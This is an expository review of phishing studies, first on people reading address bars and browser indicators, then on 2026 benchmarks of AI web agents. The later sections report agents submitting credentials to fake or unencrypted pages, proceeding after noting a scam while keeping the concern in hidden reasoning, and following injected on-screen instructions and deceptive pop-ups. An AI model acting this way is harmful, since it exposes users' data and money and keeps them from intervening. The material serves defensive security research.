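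Alsharnouby and colleagues tracked the eyes of 21 people, recruited mainly at Carleton University in Canada, as they judged 14 phishing sites and 10 genuine ones in Chrome. The researchers primed participants by explaining phishing first, but participants still spent 85% of their viewing time on the content of the pages. They spent about 6% on the lock, the "https" and the address, and the remaining 9% on parts of the browser that give no evidence about a site, such as the back button.

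All 21 participants looked at the address bar at some point, and 14 mentioned the address at least once. But only three noticed that two fake university pages were at cartelon.ca instead of carleton.ca. At least eight people called each of these pages fake, so most of them must have had some other reason. Some complained that the content was outdated, although it was identical to the real site's. The 53% of fakes that participants identified therefore includes some they got right for the wrong reasons.

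Links on the copied pages led to the real site, so the domain name changed when participants clicked them. Many did not notice or understand the change, and they called the fake genuine because they had ended up on a genuine page. Three others said afterwards that they knew the "s" in "https" meant secure but had forgotten to check for it. They forgot even though they were looking for fakes, so priming does not completely remove inattention.

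People who spent more time looking at the browser chrome tended to identify more sites correctly. The correlation was 0.55, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. One participant spent 43% of the time on the chrome and judged 21 of the 24 sites correctly, while another spent 4% and judged 10 correctly. There were exceptions, including someone who spent only 5% and judged 18 correctly.

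This does not show that looking longer makes people better at spotting fakes. The correlation was weaker, at 0.40, for the lock, "https" and address alone, and would narrowly miss significance in a two-sided test. If reading the address had produced the higher scores, the correlation should have been strongest for these areas. People who investigate actively may instead tend to spend more time looking at the chrome. The three best scorers looked up the organisations in a search engine and compared the results with the site in front of them, as the best scorer in Dhamija and colleagues' experiment had sometimes done.

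### Telling people to look

In two experiments, researchers told people to look at the address bar, which is a more direct test of the effect of looking. Both experiments studied domain highlighting, in which the browser shows the domain name in black and the rest of the address in grey.

Lin, Greenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Does Domain Highlighting Help People Identify Phishing Sites?*, showed 22 people at the University of Calgary eight genuine and eight fake web pages in Internet Explorer 8. Participants first rated the safety of each page using any evidence they liked. The researchers then told them to focus on the address bar, without explaining what to look for, and had them rate the pages again.

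The browser highlighted the domain name in both rounds, so the experiment could not show whether highlighting helped. Xiong and colleagues added a comparison without highlighting. They recruited 320 people through Mechanical Turk to rate screenshots of login pages in two rounds, with a new set of six pages in each round. They also tested 32 students in a laboratory with an eye tracker.

The table shows how participants rated the fakes before and after the instruction to focus on the address bar. The remaining ratings were "unsure". The figures for Xiong and colleagues are shares of participants, grouped by their average rating of the fakes.

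| Experiment | Safe, before | Safe, after | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 57% | 44% | 25% | 34% |
| Xiong and colleagues, online | 49% | 32% | 26% | 42% |
| Xiong and colleagues, laboratory | 56% | 16% | 16% | 59% |

The instruction helped in all three tests. Ratings of the genuine pages did not change significantly, so people had not simply become more suspicious of everything.

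Highlighting the domain had no significant effect. In the first round online, 26% of people rated the fake sites unsafe with highlighting and 25% without it. In the second round, the figures were 46% and 37%. Highlighting may have helped people a little once they were looking at the address, but the difference could be chance.

The eye-tracking data suggest why the benefit was so small. Without highlighting, students looking at a fake page's address focused on its left end, where the address begins and browsers put the lock. With highlighting, they looked more at the domain name, but 15 of the 16 students who saw highlighted names did not know what the highlighting was for. The evidence for this shift in gaze comes from heat maps, which show where a group's gaze was concentrated. The total time students spent looking at the address bar did not differ significantly.

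### How much of the failure was inattention

The change between rounds gives a rough measure of how many people had accepted the fakes because they weren't looking at the address. The instruction reduced "safe" ratings of fakes by just under a quarter in Lin and colleagues' experiment, by just over a third in Xiong and colleagues' online test and by nearly three-quarters in their laboratory test. The laboratory figure is the least precise because it comes from only 32 students. Xiong and colleagues suspect that these students did better because they were more engaged than the people working online.

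Inattention is probably a bigger problem in everyday browsing than these figures suggest, because participants were already judging the pages' safety in the first round. Even then, 15 of the 32 students said they had relied only on how the pages looked, but none said so after the instruction.

Some of the improvement may have come from practice, though, because the instruction always came second and neither experiment had a group that repeated the task without it. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, people could also have improved without reading the domain name, because all the genuine pages used HTTPS and none of the fakes did. When students mentioned the address bar, they mostly talked about the lock, "https" or the length of the address. The same instruction might help less today, when nearly all phishing sites have HTTPS.

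The students looked at the address bar only briefly, even after being told to look at it. They spent between 0.4 and 1.0 seconds per page on it in the first round, depending on the condition, and between 0.9 and 1.5 seconds in the second, after the instruction. In the first round, students who looked longer at a fake page's address tended to rate the page as less safe, but this relationship disappeared in the second. One explanation is that people who check an address unprompted tend to know what to look for or already suspect something, and that telling others to look gives them neither the knowledge nor the suspicion.

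Xiong and colleagues describe a browser extension by Miyamoto and colleagues that used eye tracking to make people check the address bar before typing anything. Its developers found that this helped, but the extension cannot help someone who looks at a false address and accepts it.

Lin and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, and heard some notice evidence that a page was fake but give it too little weight, as subjects in the toolbar study had. One noticed the digit 1 in paypa1 but trusted the page because the site was familiar. Another, looking at a fake bank page, said the highlighted part was "strange" but that "banks are secure".

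The researchers sorted participants by how they judged the pages. Nine used only the content, seven consistently checked the address bar, and six did some of each. Those who consistently checked the address bar generally did best, and one of them caught every fake. But four of the seven missed at least half of the fakes, so even regular checking did not reliably protect them.

### Reading an address by itself

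*Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators* (Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested what people understand when they see only the address, without the page, and can give it their full attention. The 94 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, each saw about 20 addresses and were asked which website each one led to. They answered correctly for 93% of the real addresses but only 40% of the misleading ones.

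Participants could have reached the 93% without knowing how to read an address, because the real addresses came from well-known organisations and anyone who spotted a familiar name would get the right answer. Looking for a familiar name fails with bofa.com.sign-in.info, which is unrelated to Bank of America. In a separate exercise, participants highlighted the parts of an address that identified the site, and only 16% consistently looked for the full domain name. Yet 96% thought their abilities and strategies protected them well enough.

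The 40% combines several kinds of difficulty. Some of the misleading addresses tested whether people knew which part of an address shows ownership. Others contained a misspelling, such as twittter.com, or non-Latin letters that resemble Latin ones, which people can miss even if they know which part to check. Participants also saw the real addresses first, which may have led them to expect that later ones would be real too.

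Albakry, Vaniea and Wolters (2020) tested knowledge of the rules more directly in *What is this URL's Destination?* They gave 1,929 people a list of options and asked them to choose where each of 23 addresses would lead, without mentioning security in the instructions. They wanted to know whether people could tell profile.facebook.com, which belongs to Facebook, from facebook.profile.com, which belongs to the owner of profile.com.

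Only 8.3% of participants could reliably make this kind of distinction. About a third (32.9%) always chose the organisation named in the address, wherever the name appeared. The group that used technology most did only slightly better than the others. Participants also tended to feel safer about an address if they thought it led to a named organisation, so misreading an address could reassure them.

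Inattention can explain little of this, because reading the address was the whole task. Most participants did not know that ownership depends on the right-hand end of the domain name. Albakry and colleagues quote Tim Berners-Lee, who wrote the standard for web addresses, regretting that "the syntax is so clumsy". He would have preferred to write www.example.com/foo as com/example/foo, which runs from general to specific throughout.

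People who don't know the rule may still use the address as evidence. Tsow and Jakobsson found that pages seemed more authentic to respondents when the words in the address fitted the content, and this mattered much more than signs of HTTPS. A phisher can choose an address that fits the page.

Albakry and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gavett and colleagues in which people saw addresses such as amazon.jigdee.com before opening the sites. The vast majority logged in to the fake sites without concern. The only people who refused were a small percentage of the older adults.

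Teaching people the rule would help with addresses like these, but an attacker can design an address that even an expert could not tell from the real one. Stark (2019), a Google researcher who worked on Chrome's address display, makes this point in the talk *The URLephant in the Room*.

### Hiding the company name in Chrome

The company name that browsers showed for extended-validation certificates was meant to be easier to understand than an address. Thompson and colleagues hid it from 1% of Chrome's users and looked for signs that they had become more cautious on the affected sites. The table compares these users with the control group over two weeks. The figures are rates per page visit, except for the card suggestions.

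| Behaviour on sites with extended-validation certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Closed the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Submitted a form | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Accepted a suggestion to fill in saved card details | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Started a download | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Opened the panel of site information | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was significant. The name was part of the button that opened the panel, so some people may have clicked it by accident or out of curiosity. Few of the additional clicks led people to use the controls inside the panel. Hiding the name cut openings of the panel by more than 90%, but use of the controls fell by only about a third, from roughly 11 to 7 uses per 100,000 page visits. The researchers say the differences for individual controls may be due to chance.

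The study did not detect an effect, and it was large enough to rule out all but small changes in the averages. For form submissions, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.30 percentage points to a rise of 0.37, so hiding the name is unlikely to have prevented more than about one submission in 145.

The effect on logins could still be larger than that average, because a form can also be a search box. If one in ten submissions was a login, up to about 7% of logins could have disappeared and the total would still be within this interval.

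Thompson and colleagues also examined each of the 20 most-visited sites with these certificates. On five of them, users made fewer visits when the name was hidden, by a statistically significant margin. Only one of these differences remained significant after the researchers corrected for making 60 comparisons. Users in the control group averaged 18.6 visits to that site, and users who could not see the name averaged 14.3. This may be a real effect, but the researchers could not adjust for how much each group browsed overall. The same people may also have visited several of the five sites, so the five results may not be independent evidence.

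The experiment cannot show why most people's behaviour stayed the same. They were on genuine sites with the correct domain name, so carrying on was the right decision. Someone who noticed that the company name was missing, checked the domain and continued would look the same in the data as someone who noticed nothing. The name also disappeared from every site at once, whereas the victim of a phishing attack would see it missing from one site and still present on others. The result does show that removing the name rarely stops people when nothing else is wrong.

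Even a user who always checked the company name could be fooled. A researcher registered a company called "Stripe, Inc.", the name of a well-known payments firm, in a different US state and obtained an extended-validation certificate for it. Chrome displayed only the company's name and country, so the two certificates would have looked the same in the address bar. The domain names still differed, but showing the company name was supposed to save users from having to read them.

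A wrong country code beside a company's name does little to warn users. Thompson and colleagues showed 592 people in the United States a PayPal login page and 650 in the United Kingdom an HSBC one. Some saw the correct country code beside the company name, some saw the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil, and some saw no code. The code made no significant difference to how comfortable people said they would feel logging in. Among participants who explained their answers, at most 8% in the US and 5% in the UK mentioned in any version that the code looked odd.

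Apple's Safari browser had stopped displaying the company name and coloured the domain name green instead. In a survey of 595 people, this change had no significant effect on comfort either. Some participants who saw only the company name said they were uneasy because they could not see the address.

### Seven ways to display an address

The researchers also tried to make the address itself easier to use. In November 2018 they showed 1,180 Americans a picture of Google's login page with the address accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com, which belongs to the link-shortening service TinyURL. Each person saw one of seven address displays, six of which used colour or layout to emphasise "tinyurl.com".

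When asked to identify the website, 85% said it was Google and 13% correctly named it from the address. Most people in every group said they would feel comfortable logging in, and the differences between the groups were not significant. One person felt very comfortable "because the URL looks like a Google page should", which suggests they had looked at the address and misread it.

Xiong and colleagues had suggested moving the domain name to the left end of the address, where people already looked. One of the seven displays came close to this, showing only "tinyurl.com" at the left of the bar. Among participants who explained their answers, 32% of those who saw it said the address looked odd, compared with 23% of those who saw Chrome's usual display. Another 13% had unspecified doubts about the site's safety, compared with 2% with Chrome's display. But the two groups did not differ significantly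 in how comfortable they said they would feel logging in.

With about 170 people per display, the survey could have missed a modest benefit, but Thompson and colleagues think a large one is unlikely. They recommend that browsers rely less on people noticing the address and instead interrupt them with an active warning when a domain name looks suspicious, for example because it closely resembles a popular site's. Software would then compare the names, but people would still have to believe the warning.

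## AI agents tested on the same signals

A web agent uses a language model to read a description of the page and decide what to do next, so it can misread a signal or give it too little weight, much as a person can. Unlike a password manager, it doesn't automatically compare domain names.

Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes an early demonstration from 2025. The security company tested AI browsers on a fake Walmart shop and a real phishing page imitating the bank Wells Fargo. iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* reports that the AI browser Comet followed a link in a phishing email and automatically filled in the user's bank credentials, though the fake shop did not fool it every time. The demonstration showed that such failures happen but did not measure how often. In 2026, researchers ran much larger tests.

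### How an agent perceives a page

An agent works in a loop. Its software describes the current page to the model, the model chooses an action such as clicking or typing, and the software carries out the action and describes the result. The description may be a screenshot, the text of the page, or an accessibility list, which names the page's buttons, links and text boxes. Agents often receive a combination of these (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, *LoginTrap*, 2026). Others receive only screenshots and choose a position on the screen to click. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls these computer-use agents, and *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) describes a recent shift in research towards purely visual input. Some agents also receive the page's true address as a line of text. The browser supplies that line, so a web page cannot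 draw over it.

### Eight signs of a fake login page

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents send passwords to the wrong place. The agents received each page's address, text and form fields, but no screenshot. The researchers invented all 15 services, including banks, shops and health portals, so the models could not have learned the official addresses in training.

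Each phishing case contained one of eight signs that something was wrong. Most appeared only in the address, and the page otherwise matched the genuine one. Every phishing case had a genuine counterpart that involved the same service and a similar request, which exposed models that stayed safe by refusing everything.

In the main test, the user gave the agent an address and asked it to log in to a named service there. Of the seven models, Claude Sonnet 5 did best, submitting account information in 19.9% of the phishing cases. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, did worst, at 76.7%. In the genuine cases, the models failed to submit anything 0.1% to 13.7% of the time, depending on the model.

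The table shows how often four of the models leaked information for each sign. There were 32 cases per sign.

| Sign | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right domain, but no HTTPS | 90.6% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Right name, wrong suffix | 43.8% | 34.4% | 40.6% | 75.0% |
| Numeric address | 34.4% | 6.2% | 37.5% | 93.8% |
| Page and domain name different services | 25.0% | 15.6% | 37.5% | 81.2% |
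| Service's name in front of another domain | 21.9% | 9.4% | 37.5% | 81.2% |
| Look-alike character | 15.6% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Misspelled name | 9.4% | 6.2% | 37.5% | 75.0% |
| Certificate warning | 9.4% | 0.0% | 56.2% | 81.2% |

An agent that was willing to log in at all could not have avoided some of these failures. In half of the cases, the researchers did not tell the agent the service's official domain. An agent asked to log in to Kestrel Credit at kestrel-credit.invalid then could not know that the official address was kestrel-credit.example. Both suffixes are reserved for purposes such as testing, so neither looks more genuine. A misspelling is easier to detect, because an agent can compare "meridian-reenue" with the name of the service.

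GPT-5-mini leaked information in exactly 12 of 32 cases for each of five signs. The leaks seem to have depended little on the kind of trick, and mainly on whether the model had an official domain to compare with the address.

### Giving the agent something to compare

The researchers tested this by varying the agent's instructions. In one version, they gave the agent the official domain and told it to compare that with the page's domain before entering a password.

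| Model | Leaked, no guidance | Left genuine login undone, no guidance | Leaked, with domain and instruction | Left genuine login undone, with domain and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 18.8% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 25.5% | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% | 25.0% | 22.4% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 7.8% |
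| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 3.1% | 54.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 5.2% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

Without guidance, GPT-5-mini's two error rates added up to 97%, close to the 100% expected of a viewer who cannot tell real pages from fakes. With the official domain and the instruction, they added up to 24%. The model also completed more of the genuine logins, so it had become better at telling the pages apart rather than just more suspicious.

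General advice to act safely and use good judgement changed each model's leak rate by less than eight percentage points, and for two models the rate rose. Asking the agent to check the address first had a larger effect. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 59.9% to 9.4%, but it also left 46.9% of the genuine logins undone, compared with none after a neutral request. Some of those refusals were correct, because users had told the agent to log in only if it could confirm the address, and in half of the cases it had nothing to check the address against.

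Six of the seven models leaked less often when the user told them to hurry than when the request was neutral. Perhaps they associated urgency with phishing, but the experiment doesn't show why they leaked less.

### A password sent over plain HTTP

On the correct domain, Claude Opus 4.8 sent a password over an unencrypted connection in 29 of 32 cases but continued past a certificate warning in only 3 of 32. Schechter and colleagues had found a similar pattern among bank customers, who all logged in when HTTPS indicators were missing but often stopped at a full-page warning.

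The agents were not necessarily inattentive. The address they received included "http", and the leak counts cannot show whether a model overlooked it or decided that it did not matter. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that agents that check an address compare only the domain name and ignore the type of connection, which is also what the instruction told them to do. Following it would not have stopped an agent from sending a password over plain HTTP or past a certificate warning, since the domain was right in both cases. An agent that followed it and also turned back at every certificate warning would have leaked information only in the unencrypted cases, which were 12.5% of the total. Claude Sonnet 5 leaked at that rate, and Claude Opus 4.8 came within half a percentage point of it.

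The agents' choice was arguably reasonable. The user had asked them to log in at that address, the domain was right, and as far as the agents could tell, the server belonged to the service the user had named. The simulation also contained no network on which anyone could intercept the password.

But an agent in ordinary use cannot tell whether anyone is intercepting the connection. A bank site that asks for a password over plain HTTP in 2026 is either badly broken or fake. Chrome now asks users before connecting to such a page, and the agent could have asked its user too. Sending the password was a mistake by the standard of what an agent should do on the real web, though a more forgivable one than sending it to a stranger's domain.

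Excluding the unencrypted cases, which involve a different mistake, lowers Claude Sonnet 5's leak rate from about 20% to 10% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 31% to 23%. Plain HTTP therefore explains much of the best models' failure, but the rate for Llama 3.1 8B, the worst model, stays at 76%.

### When nobody asks for a login

In another test, the agents had all of the user's account details and were asked to sort an inbox, but not to log in anywhere. Every model leaked details less often, and the two Claude models did so in 1.8% of the phishing cases. But Claude Opus 4.8 also submitted nothing in 88.3% of the genuine cases, which Ahmed and colleagues count as false refusals. That seems harsh, because an assistant sorting email could reasonably leave logging in to the user.

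The researchers also wrote phishing emails about tasks that really needed doing. A good agent would ignore the link and log in through the official address, which it could find in its records. GPT-5-mini did this most often, in 27.7% of 672 cases. It did better when the records held a complete login address (38.1%) than when it had to take the domain from an older email (17.3%). Claude Opus 4.8 never logged in through the official address, but it also never leaked anything in these cases and nearly always flagged the problem.

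### ScamWorld: scams with the evidence on the page

The invented login pages gave agents few clues besides the address. Wu and colleagues tested a different skill with ScamWorld, a set of 363 scam websites rebuilt from reported cases. The sites are in 26 languages and include fake shops, investment schemes, rental frauds and phishing pages. The agents received a screenshot, the true address and an accessibility list.

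The researchers counted an agent as deceived if it took the final step that the scam depended on, such as making a payment or submitting a password. They made sure that an attentive agent could find a sign of the fraud on the page before that step, and added one themselves on about half of the sites. One rental site, for example, required a deposit paid to a private owner and stated that the deposit would not count towards the rent.

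GPT-5.6 Luna was deceived in 11% of its attempts and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 35%, with four other models in between. All six completed at least 94% of the tasks on 53 legitimate websites, so refusals alone do not explain the safer models' lower rates.

The agents did much better when their task was to spot scams. Asked whether a site was legitimate, they identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them earlier. During ordinary tasks, they stopped and reported a suspicious site in only 75% of attempts. Priming had a similar effect on people in the toolbar study's pilot. No model called more than 9% of the legitimate sites scams, so the direct question did not make the agents suspicious of everything.

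A one-sentence warning in the user's request had nearly the same effect as the direct question. It told the agent that some websites might be scams and to check before paying or sharing details. In the three models tested this way, the deception rate fell by 24 percentage points, and from 34% to 2% on payment tasks. Completion of legitimate tasks fell by 3 points.

The advice to act safely did little for Ahmed and colleagues' login agents, perhaps partly because it did not mention scams. These agents also often needed an official domain that they did not have, whereas an agent warned in ScamWorld could find the suspicious terms by reading the page.

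Wu and colleagues found that telling agents their payments were real and irreversible changed the deception rate by only one point. They tested this because the agents might have treated the money as pretend, just as role play may have made some of the people in earlier experiments careless. Some agents did speculate that they were in a test, but excluding those attempts changed no deception or detection rate by more than eight points.

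Hiding the address also made little difference, raising the deception rate by about two points. Only 3.2% of the agents' warnings cited the address alone, and almost all the others cited the page's content. Five of the participants in "Why Phishing Works" also judged sites by their content, and they scored worst. Judging by content worked better for the agents because the researchers had put the evidence there. The result therefore does not show that agents can do without the address on a perfect copy of a bank's login page.

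The 75% detection rate may also slightly overstate the agents' ability to detect scams. In 817 of the 1,700 attempts that ended in a warning, the agent stopped before the decisive evidence appeared on screen. It may have had other good reasons for suspicion, or it may have reacted to fake reviews and seals, some of which appeared only on the scam sites.

### Why the two tests disagree about passwords

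The agents tested in ScamWorld proceeded in 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. On credential-phishing sites, no model was deceived more than 10% of the time.

Both tests included GPT-5.6 Luna. It fell for 6% of ScamWorld's credential-phishing sites but leaked information in 49.9% of the cases in which users in Ahmed and colleagues' test asked it to log in. Since the model was the same, the gap must come from differences between the tasks in the two tests.

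The most important difference is probably whether the agent knew the brand's real domain. A ScamWorld phishing page imitates a brand on someone else's domain, and a model is likely to know a famous brand's real address. Ahmed and colleagues used invented brands and withheld the official domains in half the cases. When they supplied the domain and told the agent to compare it with the page's, GPT-5.6 Luna's leak rate fell to 20.3%. If the model leaked in all the unencrypted cases, which the instruction allowed, its rate in the remaining cases was about 9%, close to ScamWorld's 6%.

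The user's request also matters. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, users gave the agent the fake address and told it to log in there, which to some extent vouched for the site. In the inbox test, where nobody asked for a login, GPT-5.6 Luna leaked in 20.3% of cases, even though half of the cases again lacked the official domain. ScamWorld's phishing sites also tended to have content that gave them away, while most of the invented login pages differed from the genuine ones only in the address.

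ScamWorld's figure is closer to the rate for clumsy imitations of well-known companies, and Ahmed and colleagues' figure is closer to the rate for good copies of unfamiliar ones. Neither is a general rate of password theft from agents.

### Suspicion without refusal

Some agents noticed a risk but went ahead anyway. ScamWorld sites deceived agents in 492 attempts, and in 220 of these (45%) the agent had mentioned a specific risk before taking the final step. One agent noted that a site charged 200 roubles to release a 100-rouble bonus, then paid the fee.

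This is overriding, which subjects in the toolbar study also did when they read a warning and took the risk to finish their work. The agents usually gave the user's request as their reason. Other agents treated the same kind of request as a limit on what they could do, and stopped because the user had not agreed to the site's terms. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions.

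Agents' behavior depended heavily on what the site asked for. After raising a concern, agents still paid in 328 of 1,433 attempts (23%), but handed over credentials, card details or wallet access in only 3 of 360. In most of the attempts where an agent proceeded despite a concern, it mentioned the concern only in its internal reasoning, not in its visible responses, so a user who was watching would often have had no chance to step in.

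Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, found the same behaviour with passwords and identity numbers. They gave four models a user's personal details and had them visit 91 fake websites. The models, which included GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were mostly older than those in ScamWorld. Without privacy advice, the models submitted critical information such as a social security number, a payment card or a password in 54.5% to 93.1% of sessions.

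The researchers then tried increasingly strong instructions. The strongest told the agent to stop before each submission and ask itself whether the site was safe, and with it the average fell from 72.7% to 49.4%. Even then, Roy and colleagues report, agents submitted critical information in 35.9% of sessions where they had expressed suspicion in their reasoning, and in 66.1% of sessions where they had not.

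Suspicion was therefore associated with greater safety but did not guarantee it. The 35.9% may exaggerate how often agents overrode their own judgement, because an agent that becomes suspicious only after submitting the data has not overridden anything. Llama 4 Scout, for example, had already submitted a social security number and a card number when it wrote the sentence that gave the paper its title.

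It is also unclear how well these agents could tell fake sites from genuine ones. The researchers report no leaks on ten harmless sites that asked for the same information. That could mean the agents submitted nothing there, in which case they failed to complete legitimate forms, or that nothing reached an attacker, which was certain in advance. Either way, the result doesn't show that the agents gave information to the right sites and withheld it from the wrong ones, as the paired cases in *CredLeakBench* can.

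Urgent wording had no significant effect in this study either. The researchers recommend that separate software inspect what the agent is about to send, without waiting for the agent to say that it has noticed something.

### People and agents on the same pages

None of these tests included people, so they cannot show whether agents are more or less careful than the users they replace. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested people and agents on the same 234 web pages. They chose 39 ordinary tasks, such as looking up a flight booking, and made six altered versions of the page for each. Thirty-nine people did six tasks each, using an invented person's details, and six agents did all 234. The researchers told both groups to protect that person's privacy.

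The table shows how often five of the alterations worked on people and on three of the agents. Operator was OpenAI's own agent, and the other two used general-purpose models. All three are much less capable than the models of late 2026.

| Alteration | People | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for irrelevant personal data | 74% | 77% | 23% | 8% |
| Link to a phishing page | 38% | 38% | 38% | 0% |
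| Harmful clause in a privacy policy | 90% | 74% | 67% | 18% |
| Paid subscription already switched on | 77% | 87% | 97% | 74% |
| Emotional appeal to buy a subscription | 69% | 3% | 3% | 0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were as likely as people to follow the phishing link and enter personal data. The three agents not shown in the table did so less often, at rates from 3% to 28%, and Operator never did. Because of its caution, Operator completed only about a quarter of the tasks on those pages, while the people completed all of them.

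The clearest difference was in the response to emotional appeals (last row), which persuaded most people but almost no agents, probably because buying a subscription was not part of the agents' task. This narrow focus on the task could also explain why agents left an unwanted subscription switched on. It is unclear whether people did better there, because the paper gives their rate as 36% in the text and 77% in the table.

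The privacy policy results do not allow a fair comparison between agents and people, because an agent failed only if it carried out an instruction hidden in the policy, whereas a person failed by accepting the policy and then entering the requested data. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents follow the fine print too obediently and people hardly read it. That is plausible, but they did not measure what either group had read.

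The study weakens the idea that a person watching an agent would catch its mistakes, because all but one of the 39 people accepted a policy containing a malicious instruction. It provides little evidence about browser security indicators, though, since every alteration was in the content area, not the address bar.

### The missing test of fake browser chrome

Ahmed and colleagues' agents received no image of the page, and ScamWorld's received the true address as text alongside the screenshot. Both tests measured whether an agent paid attention to accurate information and judged it sensibly. Neither included a picture-in-picture attack, and no published experiment appears to have tested an agent with a fake address bar or a fake browser login window.

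The closest evidence concerns fake warnings. ScamWorld has nine sites that imitate a warning from an operating system, a browser or a software company, and none of them deceived any of the six models. ClawTrap's *Demo 2 / Attack B* added a fake security alert to the real Google homepage, and models including GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 recognised it as suspicious. But the user had only asked what was on the page, so the alert wasn't blocking the agents' task. Alarming language is also a clue that a warning is fake. A well-made fake login window looks familiar and works without alarming language, so a model that resists fake warnings may still be deceived by one.

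An agent that receives the page's true address as text could detect a fake address bar drawn on the page by comparing the two addresses, which would differ. However, ScamWorld's agents seldom relied on the address.

If an agent sees only screenshots of the browser's content area, the real address bar never appears in them, so any address bar the agent sees must be part of the page. An agent that understood this could reject every fake browser window, but one that didn't might accept the drawn address, since nothing else in the screenshot would contradict it.

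If the software captures the whole screen, the agent sees what a person would see. The equal-acceptance argument then applies to the agent too when a fake fills the screen and reproduces every detail.

Experiments with other kinds of misleading content suggest that agents often trust what is on the screen. In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) placed malicious instructions in visible parts of web pages and messages. On certain platforms, the instructions deceived agents with control of a whole computer up to 51% of the time, and agents confined to a browser up to 100% of the time. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used pop-ups that looked like routine requests and adapted them to each defence they tested. The agents completed the attacker's goal about 92% of the time, whether they worked from screenshots alone or also had a list of the page's elements. The screenshots did not show where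 the buttons led, so an agent could judge only whether the request made sense.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows that even when an agent's plan is fixed in advance, a false visual cue can still mislead the part of the system that finds things on the screen.

Training can help agents detect deception only when the screenshot contains evidence of it. In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) reduced agents' susceptibility to deceptive interfaces by 53.8% with a method that included feedback on their mistakes. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes an attack that changes what a click does without changing any pixels in the screenshot. The agent in that experiment reported that it had clicked the order button shown in the screenshot, but the form went to the attacker.
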